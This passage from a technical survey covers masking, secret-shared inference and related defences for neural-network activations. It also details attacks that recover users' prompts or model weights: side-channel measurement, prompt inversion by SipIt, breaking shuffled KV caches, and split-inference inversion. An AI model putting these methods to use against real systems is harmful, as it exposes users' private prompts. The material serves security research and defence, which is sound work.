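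Faust and colleagues' construction for bits tolerates a fixed misreading probability, however many shares it uses, but it relies on special components whose inner workings do not leak. The number of shares is also a problem, because the security bound is exponential in k·p⁶, where k is the number of shares and p is now the misreading probability. For p = 0.25, k·p⁶ grows by one for every 4,096 shares, and the exponent is k·p⁶ times a constant that the theorem leaves unspecified.

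Much recent work tries to remove the factor |F| from the bound of Duc and colleagues. The factor arises because a random probe shows either everything or nothing. To imitate a reading that always reveals the first bit of a byte, the probe would have to show the whole byte every time. The factor matters most for newer, quantum-resistant ciphers, many of which compute with large numbers. *Improved Reductions from Noisy to Bounded and Probing Leakages via Hockey-Stick Divergences*, by Obremski, Ribeiro and colleagues, adds a second parameter to the measure of noise, which reduces the loss for bytes but does not eliminate it. *From Random Probing to Noisy Leakages Without Field-Size Dependence* (Brian, Dziembowski and Faust, 2024) gives a route from random probing to noisy leakage that avoids the factor.

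Other proofs avoid random probing altogether. *A Formal Security Proof of Masking* (Ueno, Inoue and colleagues, 2025) does so with a stronger condition on the noise. *Bypassing the Random-Probing Model in Masking Security Proofs* (Béguinot, Brian and Masure, 2026) shows that for the masked circuit of Ishai and colleagues with protection against one probe, the noise requirement need grow only with the square root of |F|. For bytes, that is a factor of 16 instead of 256, ignoring constants. The paper also presents two masked implementations, one more secure under random probing and the other more secure under the more realistic noisy readings, so an engineer who relied on the random-probing model would pick the wrong one.

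Devices may not be noisy enough for any of these theorems. In *t-Probing (In-)Security*, Hesse, Feldtkeller and colleagues (2025) attacked part of a post-quantum scheme that had been proven secure against ten probes. The attack needed only one measurement trace and succeeded even at high noise levels. The proof was correct, but extending its guarantee to a real device can require more noise than engineers can easily produce. Non-uniformly distributed shares, which are increasingly common in post-quantum cryptography, can raise the requirement further.

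### When parts of a computation leak separately

Goldwasser and Rothblum's construction needs no noise. It divides a program into small pieces and lets the observer learn a limited number of bits about each piece. These bits can come from any function of the piece's data, however hard to compute. The construction works for any program and doesn't require leak-free hardware or assume a limit on the observer's computing power.

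The construction stores each secret bit as two vectors of bits, a key and a ciphertext. Multiplying them coordinate by coordinate and XORing the products gives the secret bit. A few bits of information about the key and a few about the ciphertext reveal almost nothing about the secret if the observer obtains them separately. But a function that receives both vectors can compute the secret and report it in one bit.

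The theorem therefore assumes that data leak only while a piece of the computation is using them, and that the observer never applies one function to all the data at once. These assumptions may be reasonable for a chip that handles its data in stages, but they do not hold if the observer saves a complete layer of activations and analyses it as a whole.

### Leakage functions too simple to decode the shares

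Faust and colleagues also protect circuits against an observer who applies one function to all the wires at once, without noise. They divide the attacker into a measuring instrument and an analyst. The instrument reads every wire, but it can compute only simple functions of the values and report a limited number of bits per run. The analyst, who may have unlimited computing power, receives only those bits.

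Their main example of simple functions is the class AC⁰, which contains functions that a circuit of limited size can compute with a fixed number of layers of AND and OR gates, plus NOT gates. Each AND or OR gate may have any number of inputs. Johan Håstad proved in the 1980s that such circuits cannot compute the XOR of many bits, or even predict it much better than chance, unless they are enormous. If a secret is the XOR of k random shares, an AC⁰ instrument can therefore take all k shares as input and still reveal almost nothing about the secret.

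The proof must also cover the wires inside the masked gates. Faust and colleagues construct a reconstructor, a procedure that takes a gate's input and output shares and generates plausible values for the wires in between. The reconstructor is a very shallow circuit. If an instrument could distinguish the generated values from real ones, joining it to the reconstructor would give a slightly deeper circuit that could distinguish shares of 0 from shares of 1, which Håstad's theorem rules out. Because the reconstructor adds depth, the guarantee covers instruments a few layers shallower than those in Håstad's theorem.

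An instrument within the class can read a limited selection of wires, estimate how many wires carry a 1, or count the 1s exactly in a small enough group. It cannot count the 1s exactly across all wires, because the last binary digit of that count is an XOR. Faust and colleagues acknowledge that this leaves out many practical attacks, since engineers often model power consumption as this kind of count. The limit on output also excludes an instrument that copies every wire. Copying requires no computation, but an analyst with the copy could XOR the shares afterwards.

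In the theorem, even this limited protection takes (2λ)^(D+6) shares for each bit, where λ is the number of bits the instrument reports and D is its number of layers. For ten bits and two layers, that is 25.6 billion shares. The construction also needs many copies of a component that produces random bits with an XOR of 0 and does not leak its inner workings. Guy Rothblum later removed that component by adding a computational assumption. Eric Miles and Emanuele Viola extended the protection to instruments with a limited number of XOR gates and, under further assumptions, to broader classes. Each extension needs its own proof or assumption that the new class cannot decode the shares.

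The guarantee ends once an instrument can compute the XOR of the shares, because the wires still determine the secret completely. Adding one gate with k inputs is enough for an instrument that extracts almost nothing to extract the exact secret. Noise, including noise that a developer deliberately adds to activations, gives more durable protection because it limits every decoder.

Linear guardedness, which covers only linear predictors of a feature, has the same weakness as the AC⁰ guarantee. If x₁ and x₂ are two random shares of a secret bit, no weighted sum of them is correlated with the bit. But the bit equals x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂, so a predictor that can also multiply the two shares recovers it every time.

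## Can a neural network be run on masked activations?

The theorem of Ishai and colleagues applies to any circuit made of logic gates, including one that runs a neural network. Its guarantee therefore covers activations, provided that the network computes on shares from the first layer to the last. Engineers have done this on single chips, where all the shares are close together, and across separate servers that each hold one share.

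### A masked digit classifier

Engineers built the first masked networks to prevent theft of a model's weights. Anyone who buys a device with a trained model inside can measure the chip's power consumption, which can reveal the weights. *MaskedNet* (Dubey, Cammarota and Aysu, 2020) showed this on a chip that recognises handwritten digits. The chip runs a binarized network, in which every weight and every hidden activation is +1 or −1. Each unit adds or subtracts each input according to its weight, then outputs +1 if the total is positive and −1 otherwise. Early in the first layer, one register holds the sum of four pixels, so the four secret weights allow only 16 possible sums. An attacker who knows the images can predict the power consumption for each possibility and see which prediction fits. The right one stood out with 99.99% confidence after about 45,000 measurements.

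Addition works on each share separately, so the chip could try to mask a sum by splitting each pixel p into a random number r and the difference p − r, adding up the two sets of shares, and combining the totals at the end. If numbers wrap around at a fixed modulus, as hours do on a clock, both shares are uniformly random. But neural networks normally use ordinary positive and negative integers, and then the sign of p − r depends on p. Suppose p is 200 and r is a random number from 0 to 255. With a weight of +1 the chip processes p − r, which is negative 21% of the time, and with a weight of −1 it processes r − p, which is negative 78% of the time. The sign bit of a single share therefore reveals a lot about the weight.

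*MaskedNet* hid the sign bit with circuits meant to draw the same power whatever data they process, which requires close control over the chip's layout. Later in 2020 the same three researchers presented BoMaNet, which masks every operation at the level of gates. An adder computes each bit of a sum with XORs, which are easy to compute on shares, but it needs AND gates to carry a digit to the next position. BoMaNet replaces each AND gate with a masked version that has extra registers to protect against glitches.

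The network has 784 inputs, one per pixel, three hidden layers of 1,010 units each, and ten outputs. With every value split into two shares, the masked chip takes up 5.9 times the area of the unprotected one. It is only 3.5% slower, because the masked adder starts new additions before earlier ones finish and so still completes one per clock cycle. The researchers recorded 2 million power traces and found no first-order leakage, meaning no single moment at which the average power depended on the data.

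The masking in this work was meant to keep the weights secret. The attacker chooses the images, so there was no reason to hide them. The hidden activations needed masking because someone who knows the image could work backwards from them to the weights. A masked chip therefore protects activations as a by-product, but it still loads the original pixels unmasked.

### What later masked chips achieved

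Gate-level masking takes much more hardware than masking by addition. Dubey, Ahmad and colleagues (2022), in *ModuloNET*, estimate that a masked 15-bit adder in BoMaNet's style takes 716 lookup tables, the small blocks of logic in a programmable chip, and 45 fresh random bits per clock cycle. Masking by addition needs only a second ordinary adder of five to ten lookup tables. They therefore changed the network so that its sums wrap around at a modulus larger than their normal range, which prevents the sign bit from leaking. The chip then needs gate-level masking only for steps such as comparisons. This reduced the number of lookup tables from 5.4 times that of an unprotected chip to 3 times, and the number of storage cells from 6.8 times to 4.5. Accuracy fell by 0.27 percentage points on handwritten digits and by 0.77 on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs.

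Dubey and colleagues also give proofs for the new components. They show that a single probe of the weighted sums, the activation function or the output layer reveals nothing about the secret values, even when glitches occur. The proofs for converting between the two kinds of shares ignore glitches, but the researchers note that published replacements would close this gap. As in the original theorem, the observer cannot probe the encoder that creates the first shares.

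The measurements agree with the proofs. The team compared a million power traces for one fixed input with a million for random inputs. The two sets differed clearly when the random bits were switched off, but the test found no difference when they were on. A full-size run took 1.9 seconds at the slow clock speed needed for clean measurements, so the team tested a network with only 64 units per hidden layer. Heat or a higher voltage can make neighbouring wires affect each other, which can cause a design that is secure under normal conditions to leak.

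The overhead of masking varies widely across other chips. *A Threshold Implementation-Based Neural Network Accelerator With Power And Electromagnetic Side-Channel Countermeasures* describes one that protects the inputs as well as the weights but takes 64% more area and up to 5.5 times the energy. *BlackJack* (2023) cites a general-purpose processor whose masked version is 141 times slower, and another, modified for neural networks, that is only twice as slow.

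With two shares, an observer who combines readings from two moments can still recover the secret. *Guarding Machine Learning Hardware Against Physical Side-Channel Attacks* (2021), a longer account of BoMaNet, randomly reorders the computation to make this harder. Using more shares would be the principled solution, but Dubey and colleagues leave that for future work because designers of masked ciphers are still finding flaws when they extend their gadgets to withstand more probes.

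### The price of more probes

The masked AND gate gives a rough idea of how much more computation and randomness extra shares would require. With t + 1 shares, it needs (t + 1)² products and t(t + 1)/2 random bits. As an example, assume a layer of 4,096 activations, the width of the smaller DeepSeek-V4 model, with each activation going through one comparison made of 15 AND gates. This is a low estimate, since the nonlinear functions in a language model need more gates.

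| Wire probes (t) | Shares per value | Products per AND gate | Random bits per AND gate | Random data per token in one layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 7.7 kB |
| 10 | 11 | 121 | 55 | 0.42 MB |
| 100 | 101 | 10,201 | 5,050 | 39 MB |
| 4,096 | 4,097 | 16.8 million | 8.4 million | 64 GB |

If the weights are public, the chip can do a matrix multiplication by multiplying each share by the weights separately. The work then grows only in proportion to the number of shares, but 4,097 shares still take 4,097 times the work. If the weights are secret too, every product of a weight and an activation needs a masked multiplication, and the work for each one grows with the square of the number of shares. The method of Goyal and colleagues would greatly reduce the amount of random data needed.

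The last row of the table also gives less protection than it seems to. The layer now has about 16.8 million wires that carry shares, but the theorem only covers an observer who reads 4,096 of them. Adding shares doesn't help against someone who copies the whole layer from the chip's memory. To prevent that, the shares need to be kept in separate places so that no single observer can reach them all.

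### Splitting the activations between servers

In secret-shared inference, a client splits a prompt into two random shares and sends one to each of two servers run by different organisations. Each server may process billions of values, but it has only one share of each. This replaces the limit on how many wires an observer may read with an assumption that the servers don't collude, meaning that they don't pool what they know.

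Each server can add shares, or multiply them by public weights, without contacting the other. Products of two secret values, which attention requires, need some preparation. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *PermLLM*, describe the usual method. Before the prompt arrives, a third party gives the servers shares of two random numbers u and v and of their product uv. To multiply x by y, the servers reveal x − u and y − v to each other and use the identity

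xy = (x − u)(y − v) + (x − u)v + u(y − v) + uv.

Suppose numbers wrap around at 100, with x = 7, y = 6, u = 90 and v = 45. The servers reveal only x − u = 17 and y − v = 61, and keep everything else in shares. Modulo 100, the terms (x − u)(y − v), (x − u)v, (y − v)u and uv are 37, 65, 90 and 50, and their sum is 42, which is xy. Since u and v are uniformly random, the revealed numbers are too, so they carry no information about x or y.

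Comparisons and other nonlinear steps take more work. In *FuseFSS* (Ma, Li and Schmid, 2026), both servers see each activation x as x + r, where r is a fresh random number. A dealer has already given each server a key that depends on r. Each server applies its key to x + r and gets a share of the answer to a question such as whether x is below zero, but learns neither the answer nor r. Every activation needs its own r, because subtracting two values masked with the same r would give the exact difference between the activations.

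Ma and colleagues ran Llama-3.1-8B, a language model with about 8 billion public weights, on 64 tokens in 10.6 seconds, using one workstation graphics card per server. Preparing the keys took another 6.6 seconds and produced 160 GB of data, which the servers can use only once. Going from 16 tokens to 64 added 77 GB, or about 1.6 GB per token, so a prompt of a thousand tokens would need about 1.7 TB if the growth stayed linear. Distance between the servers also adds a lot of time. The much smaller BERT-base model took 1.1 seconds on 128 tokens, but the researchers project 9.9 seconds over a wide-area network.

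These are good results for the field. *Towards Privacy-Preserving LLM Inference via Covariant Obfuscation* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that BumbleBee, an earlier two-party system, takes about eight minutes to generate one token with a 7-billion-weight model. *LLM-Redactor* (Agyemang, Kponyo and colleagues, 2026) reports that multi-party inference is usually 100 to 1,000 times slower than ordinary inference. Fully homomorphic encryption, which lets a single server compute on data it can't decrypt, is 10,000 to 100,000 times slower than ordinary inference for models above 100 million weights.

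Using more servers can raise the number that would have to collude. *Optimizing Privacy-Preserving Primitives to Support LLM-Scale Applications* (2025) explains Shamir's scheme, in which the secret is the constant term of a random polynomial of degree t and each server receives one point on the curve. Any t + 1 points determine the polynomial, and therefore the secret, but t points reveal nothing about the secret. *High-Throughput and Scalable Secure Inference Protocols for Deep Learning* (2026) reports tests with 11, 21, 31 and 63 parties, run on 11 cloud servers. Finding 63 organisations that will run a model together without colluding is probably harder than the computation.

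*Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) calls trusted hardware the only pragmatic option for companies that want to protect prompts today. This hardware isolates a computation from the rest of the machine, but it processes unmasked activations, so an observer who gets past the isolation can read them.

### Randomness and hardness assumptions

*FuseFSS* uses two kinds of secrecy. The number x + r carries no information about x, so more computing power does not help an observer who has only this number.

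The keys are different because they depend on r. A table of the right answer for every possible value of x + r would be far too large to send, so the keys compress this information with a pseudorandom generator. As a result, they hide r only from observers with limited computing power. An observer with unlimited power could work out r from one server's key and subtract it from x + r to get x. The theorem in *FuseFSS* therefore covers only computationally limited observers who control one server and follow the protocol.

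This difference matters for recordings. No later discovery will make a single random share readable, even after twenty years in storage. But a weakness in the pseudorandom generator could expose a masked activation that was stored together with its key.

The security of secret-shared inference can also depend on randomness alone, with no hardness assumption, if most of the servers are honest or a trusted dealer supplies all the random values. But real systems often use a pseudorandom generator to expand a short random seed, as the *ModuloNET* chip does to produce its shares, and their security then depends on a hardness assumption.

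### Shuffled and rotated activations

Nonlinear layers account for 75% to 90% of the delay in fully encrypted inference, according to studies cited in *On the (In-)Security of the Shuffling Defense in the Transformer Secure Inference* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026). Several systems avoid this delay by revealing the activations at those layers in random order. In *PermLLM* (Zheng and colleagues), the user receives the shuffled numbers, applies the nonlinear function to each one and returns the results as shares. A model with 6 billion weights then takes only about 3 seconds per token. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that this is not secure in the information-theoretic sense, but argue that thousands of numbers have too many possible orders for anyone to guess the right one.

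Shuffling changes only the order of the numbers, so the observer still gets the whole sorted list, and with it the sum and the largest value. Identifying one token from a vocabulary of 130,000 takes only 17 bits of information, and a sorted list of thousands of numbers can easily contain that much. The number of possible orders measures how hard it is to guess the original order, which the observer may not need to know.

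Li and colleagues used such leftovers to extract a model's weights. They made the network produce activation vectors that were nearly equal but shuffled differently, then matched the closest numbers across vectors. This let them put all the vectors in the same order, though not the original one, and solve a system of linear equations for the weights. The recovered weights are also in a different order, but they compute the same function. On the small models Pythia-70m and GPT-2, the queries cost about one dollar.

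Other systems use shuffling to protect stored activations. While a language model generates text, the server stores certain vectors for the earlier tokens, called the key-value cache, to avoid recomputing them. KV-Cloak protects this cache in blocks, typically of 16 rows, one per token. It rotates the vectors with a secret matrix, adds a secret marker to one row, shuffles the rows and mixes them with a second secret matrix. Sixteen rows can be ordered in about 21 trillion ways. KV-Cloak picks a new order for each block but reuses the matrices and the marker across requests.

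In *When Shuffling Fails*, Yi, Cheng and colleagues (2026) submitted prompts that repeat a single token. All the rows of a block are then identical before the marker goes in, so only the marker's position can vary, and the 21 trillion possibilities shrink to 16. From these the researchers worked out the reused secrets and could undo the protection on other users' blocks. They tested eleven models on 3,000 real user prompts and recovered every token in every complete block, but not the order within a block, which a language model then guessed. On a subset of 602 prompts, the average similarity in meaning between the reconstructed and original texts was 0.947, where 1 is a perfect match.

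The attacker must be able to read the protected cache and send requests under the same secrets as the victim. When Yi and colleagues replaced the secrets but kept their old estimates, recovery fell to 0.4%. They found that repeated tokens undermine the shuffling in *PermLLM* and one other system in the same way, but they did not carry out the full attack on either. For stored caches they recommend standard authenticated encryption, which rests on a hardness assumption that cryptographers have studied for far longer, though the server has to decrypt the cache before using it.

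Lin and colleagues propose a more elaborate scheme that has held up so far, in which the client transforms the model as well as the prompt. The client secretly shuffles the tokens in the vocabulary, adds noise to the weights and multiplies them by secret matrices. The server then runs the altered model as usual. On a DeepSeek model with 671 billion weights, this reduced accuracy by at most 3.5% and had almost no effect on speed. The attacks the researchers tried recovered fewer than 5% of tokens. They also use the noise to derive an upper bound on leakage, but the 5% figure comes from those particular attacks, and a new attack may recover more. The shuffled vocabulary also stays the same across requests, and similar reuse made KV-Cloak vulnerable.

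Chip designers have also tried shortcuts such as MACPruning, which skips some of the less important weights at random so that an attacker's power traces no longer line up. In *Double Strike*, Casalino, Méndez Real and colleagues (2026) found that an attacker can tell from the traces which weights the chip skips, and they recovered 96% of the important weights they targeted.

### Who still sees the activations

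Masking protects activations from outsiders, such as someone measuring the chip or one of two servers, but not from a party that receives the decoded values.

Masking activations also doesn't limit what the output reveals. If the secret is whether a prompt mentions an illness, a decoded answer with advice on insulin reveals it. Outputs can also reveal weights. Zheng and colleagues note that a user who collects the model's complete scores for the next token learns about its word embeddings, the vectors that represent its vocabulary, so they shuffle the scores as well. Dubey and colleagues cite an attack that extracts the weights of a small network from its answers alone, using about 3 million queries, so even perfect masking inside the network would not stop it.

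The masking guarantee is not evidence of unlearning. The random numbers added during the computation make the shares independent of the documents that were supposed to be unlearned, even if the model has retained every one of them.

An auditor who trains a probe on one server's shares will find nothing, for the same reason. The servers could run a trained probe on the shares and decode only its output, and a linear classifier would need little compute. But someone has to train that classifier first, usually on ordinary activations, and it detects only what it was trained to detect. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that private inference may make abuse harder to monitor, and suggest checking the decoded outputs instead. To examine what the model represents internally, the auditor has to combine the shares into ordinary activations, and the masking proof doesn't limit what those reveal.

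## Why do ordinary activations fail the conditions of the proof?

The probing theorem of Ishai and colleagues depends on five conditions, and an ordinary language model meets none of them. The theorem therefore doesn't cover activations that haven't been split into shares, even though the model computes the same function as its masked version and most of the thousands of coordinates per token in a layer mean nothing obvious on their own.

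| Condition | Masked circuit | Ordinary language model |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh randomness | New random bits in every run | Same prompt, same activations |
| Trusted encoder | Splits the input into random shares out of the observer's reach | Looks up each token in a fixed table |
| Few readings | At most t wires, with t fixed in advance | Often whole layers, and even single neurons reveal something |
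| Secret defined in advance | The circuit's input | Any property of the prompt that someone may care about |
| Known distribution of values | Follows from the random bits, for every input | Depends on the weights and on what people type |

### The same prompt gives the same activations

In a masked circuit, new random bits change the values on the wires in every run, so an observer can't learn in advance which values a given input will produce. In an ordinary model, the activations are a fixed function of the prompt, apart from rounding. Anyone with a copy of the model can study that function for as long as they like before attacking.

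Alhalawani, Acar and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs*, took advantage of this. They ran Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model, on a Raspberry Pi 5 computer and held an electromagnetic sensor near the processor. For each of 50 sensitive words, such as "cancer", they recorded 2,415 traces of the model processing the same prompt. All the traces for a word therefore came from the same vector of 2,048 numbers, and they trained a neural network to estimate this vector from a trace. On a masked chip, the values would have differed in every trace.

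They then trained a second network to turn the vector back into a prompt. The training took 2.7 million prompt-vector pairs but no further measurements, because the model's weights are public and the same prompt gives the same vector on any computer. The reconstructed prompt contained the right keyword in 88.7% of 1,024 tests. The task was easy in some ways, since every test prompt asked the model to say "hello" and the keyword, and the vector was taken just before the model produced that keyword. The researchers also fixed the processor's clock speed and used a trigger signal to line up the traces, which a real attacker would have to do without. They suggest masking as one possible defence.

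### Different prompts give different activations

A deterministic function can still discard information, as a model would if it computed the same vector for every prompt. Nikolaou and colleagues rule this out for decoder-only transformers, the standard design for chatbots, in which each token's vector depends only on that token and the ones before it. They prove that, with probability one over the random choice of starting weights, different prompts lead to different final-layer vectors at the last token.

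The proof uses a property of real-analytic functions, which equal a convergent power series around every point. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume. For example, in a toy model with two weights, u and v, suppose one prompt leads to the state u² and another to the state v. The two prompts lead to the same state only if v = u². The weights that satisfy this equation form a parabola, which has no area, so randomly chosen weights lie on it with probability zero.

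For a real transformer, write θ for all the weights together and r(s; θ) for the last-token state that prompt s produces. Two prompts s and s′ collide exactly when

h(θ) = ‖r(s; θ) − r(s′; θ)‖²

is zero. A transformer consists of sums, products, exponentials, divisions by nonzero numbers and smooth activation functions, all of which are analytic, so h is analytic too. It remains to find a single choice of weights for which h is not zero. If the prompts differ in their last token or in length, one can switch off everything the layers add. The last state is then just the token's embedding plus a vector for its position, and one can choose these to be different. If the prompts differ only earlier, one can set an attention head to copy information from the first differing position to the last. The colliding weights for this pair therefore have no volume. With a finite vocabulary and a maximum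 prompt length, there are finitely many pairs, so the colliding weights for all pairs together have no volume either.

Gradient descent has zero probability of moving the weights onto this set, so the probability of a collision is still zero after any finite number of steps with step size η between 0 and 1. Each step replaces the weights θ with θ − η∇L(θ), where L is the training loss. The Jacobian determinant of this map, which measures how much it changes volumes locally, is an analytic function that is not zero everywhere, so it is zero only on a set with no volume. Outside that set, the map is locally invertible and can't send a region with positive volume into a set with none.

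The last-token state therefore determines the whole prompt. If S is the prompt and A is the state, then H(S | A) = 0 and I(S; A) = H(S), the largest value the mutual information can take. The same holds for every property of the prompt, such as whether it mentions an illness. By contrast, the mutual information is zero for t readings from a circuit that withstands t probes.

### What rounding changes

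The theorem is about exact real numbers, which computers don't use. On a computer, the possible weights form a finite grid, and a set with zero volume can contain all of them. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (von Strauss, 2025) extends the result to each layer separately, but von Strauss notes that the argument for training doesn't cover common practices such as capping large gradients or updating weights in low precision.

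Some collisions must exist. The last-token state of Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 coordinates, which take up 65,536 bits at 16 bits each. A token from the model's vocabulary of about 128,000 carries up to 17 bits, so there are more possible prompts of 3,900 tokens than possible states. This counting argument doesn't show whether any two sensible prompts collide, since nearly all of those token sequences are gibberish. It also doesn't apply to an observer who has the states at every position, because each new token then adds another 65,536 bits.

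Tests on real models have found no collisions at normal precision. Nikolaou and colleagues took 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, web pages, code and other text, and compared their last-token states in six models, about 5 billion pairs per model. They counted two states as a collision if they were within 0.000001 of each other. In Llama-3.1-8B, the closest pair was 0.001 apart after the first layer and 0.62 apart after the last. They then took the ten prompts with the closest states and added every possible next token to each. This gave more than 343 billion pairs per model, again without a collision. They also found no collisions when the weights were stored with only 4 or 8 bits.

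Rounding the activations themselves has more effect. In von Strauss's tests, rounding to 8 bits caused no collisions, but rounding to 4 bits caused 1,713 colliding pairs in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, mostly in the deeper layers. The method scaled each whole layer by its largest value, so any coordinate smaller than a fifteenth of that value became zero. Even then, an observer who sees a state shared by two prompts has to choose between only those two.

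### Reading the prompt back

Nikolaou and colleagues also present SipIt, an algorithm that recovers the prompt from the activations. It needs the model's weights and the recorded states at every position of one layer. Suppose the vocabulary consists of a, b and c, and the prompt is "a b". The first state depends only on the first token, so the observer runs the model on a, b and c separately, and only a reproduces the recorded first state. The observer then runs "a a", "a b" and "a c", and only "a b" reproduces the recorded second state.

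The search handles one token at a time, so the work grows in proportion to the length of the prompt. For 20 tokens and GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257, it takes at most about a million trials, whereas there are about 10⁹⁴ possible prompts of that length. SipIt uses gradients to decide which tokens to try first. On GPT-2 Small, it recovered all 100 test prompts of 20 tokens exactly, in 28 seconds on average, compared with more than an hour when it tried tokens in random order. On Llama-3.1-8B with 4-bit weights, it recovered all 50 prompts of 10 tokens after trying about 0.2% of the vocabulary at each position.

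An independent study got similar results with a different search method. Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, adjust an artificial token vector until it reproduces the recorded state, then look for the nearest real token. On GPT-2, they recovered 66.9% of 10-token prompts exactly, and 97.5% when they allowed more steps and checked more candidate tokens. SipIt's published code recovered every prompt in their comparison and was far faster. They also showed that an attacker can tell whether the recovery has worked without knowing the original prompt. If every token is right, the recomputed states match the recorded ones almost perfectly, but after the first wrong token the mismatch grows by about ten orders of magnitude.

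Much longer prompts are vulnerable too. Dong, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, recovered most of a 4,112-token medical prompt from a middle layer of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The recovered text had an F1 score of 86.88 out of 100, a measure that penalises both missing and wrong tokens. Developers had often assumed that deeper layers were too abstract to invert.

### Keeping the first layers private

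SipIt only works for someone who has the weights between the prompt and the recorded layer. Some systems therefore run the token lookup and the first few layers on the user's device and send only the resulting activations to a server. This setup resembles the trusted encoder in the probing theorem, which also runs where the observer can't see it.

Cunningham (2026), in *Privacy-Aware Split Inference with Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models*, built a split inference system around Mistral 7B, a model with 7 billion weights, and attacked it. The attacker trained a small network on about 880 examples of activations and the tokens that produced them. The network identified 59% of tokens when the user's device ran two layers and 35% when it ran eight. Always guessing common tokens would have identified about 3% to 5%. The test set was small and the results varied by about 10 percentage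 points between runs, but the attack was also weak, since it ignored the words around each token.

Attackers recover more text when they have more data. *Prompt Inference Attack on Distributed Large Language Model Inference Frameworks* (Luo, Yu and Xiao, 2025) describes an attacker who runs one of the servers and can also send their own prompts through the first layers. With unlimited queries, the attacker reconstructed more than 90% of other users' prompts in most settings, even when the practice data came from a different kind of text. With few queries and no practice data, the attacker still usually recovered more than half. Dong and colleagues trained a model to translate activations into text without knowing the weights, and reached an F1 score of 81.6 on prompts of about 1,000 tokens.

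All these attacks work because the private layers process every user's prompt in the same way, so anyone who can submit prompts and see the resulting activations can build a dictionary that matches one to the other. The encoder in the probing theorem would be just as secure if its design were public, because its protection comes from the new random bits in each run. To use such an encoder, the server would have to compute on the shares, as in secret-shared inference. Adding noise to the activations is another option, but it reduces accuracy.

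### When the observer has only the last state

Someone who has only the last-token state can't search for the prompt one token at a time. The state determines the prompt, but testing every possible prompt would take far too long. Nikolaou and colleagues leave finding an efficient method to future work.

*Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (Badger, 2026) trained decoders to recover a model's input from its activations, using about a day of computation on a modern graphics chip. Given the last-token state of a Llama model with about a billion weights, the decoder identified 35% of the tokens in 16-token inputs but only 5% in 512-token inputs. A small transformer with random weights gave about the same result for 512 tokens. The size of the vector doesn't explain the low accuracy, because a decoder could recover more than 95% of 256 tokens from one vector when the network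 was trained specifically to store its input there.

Training a model to predict the next word does not push it to store the earlier words in a form that is easy to read. A language model's last state can therefore hold information that nobody knows how to extract with little computation. Encryption also hides information this way, but its security rests on specific problems that cryptographers have tried to solve for decades, and nobody has connected inverting a transformer's last state to such a problem. Badger's low scores apply only to the decoders in that study.

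They also concern a harder task than many observers face. Someone who suspects that a message is one of a million known documents can run the model on each and look for a matching state. The tests for collisions suggest that only the right document would match.

### How few neurons an observer needs

An attacker who copies activations in software can usually copy the whole layer, so the probing theorem's assumption of at most t readings doesn't hold. A separate question is how much an observer could learn from only a few coordinates.

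If a linear probe can detect a secret in the activations, at least one coordinate reveals something about that secret on its own. Suppose the secret is whether a prompt mentions an illness, and a weighted sum of the coordinates has a higher average on prompts that do than on prompts that don't. The average of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the averages, so at least one coordinate must also have a different average in the two groups. That coordinate is not independent of the secret, and an observer who probes only that wire learns something. The difference may be tiny, so the practical question is how many coordinates an observer needs for a good guess.

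In sparse probing, researchers train a classifier to detect a concept using only k neurons, where a neuron is one of the internal values of an MLP. According to *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), Wes Gurnee and colleagues set k to 1 in 2023 and found that some concepts have their own neuron. An observer who knows which neuron to read can detect such a concept with one wire probe.

Later researchers mostly turned to learned dictionaries because many neurons respond to several unrelated things. One kind, a transcoder, imitates an MLP with a much larger set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) compared transcoder features with MLP neurons on 113 yes/no tasks, keeping only the most active neurons in a layer. These neurons did at least as well as the transcoder's features for all eight transcoders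 tested.

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examines which neurons Llama-3.1-8B uses to choose between verb forms such as "is" and "are" after subjects such as "the parents". Replacing all but about 200 neurons with their average values barely changed the model's preference for the right verb form. Someone who only wanted to know whether the subject was singular or plural would probably need far fewer neurons.

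### Redundancy is not secret sharing

Many features are spread over a large part of a layer. *Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations* (2023) reports experiments with linear classifiers that used only a random subset of a layer's neurons. When the subset held more than about 20% of the neurons, the classifiers did almost as well as those using the same number of principal components, the directions in which the activations vary most. Which neurons were chosen hardly mattered.

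Ordinary activations can spread a secret over many neurons, much as secret sharing spreads it over many shares, but reading more neurons can steadily improve an observer's guess, whereas an incomplete set of shares reveals nothing. Suppose 101 neurons each agree with a secret bit 60% of the time, independently of one another. An observer who reads one neuron is right 60% of the time, a majority vote of 21 neurons is right about 83% of the time, and a vote of all 101 is right about 98% of the time. If the same bit is instead split into 101 random shares that are all needed to recover it, an observer with 100 shares is right only half the time, and one with all 101 recovers the bit exactly.

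Adding redundant neurons like these makes the secret easier to read because the noise averages out across the copies. Adding shares makes it harder because the noise multiplies. A feature "distributed" across a layer may therefore be more exposed than one in a single neuron, since the observer doesn't need to know where to look.

### Could training produce shares?

A network could learn a code in which no single neuron reveals a feature. Two neurons are enough, if each looks random on its own and only their XOR gives the feature's value. Later layers could decode it, since an MLP can compute an XOR.

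The closest evidence comes from Shabalin and Piotrowski, who tested 1,500 common two-word phrases. They used selected neurons to distinguish texts that contained a phrase from texts that didn't, with an average score of 0.988, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Yet the contexts that activated these neurons most strongly almost never contained the phrase, so no neuron stood for it. For the transcoder, by contrast, the selected feature's strongest context contained the phrase in 76% of cases. Unlike shares, the ambiguous neurons still revealed a great deal.

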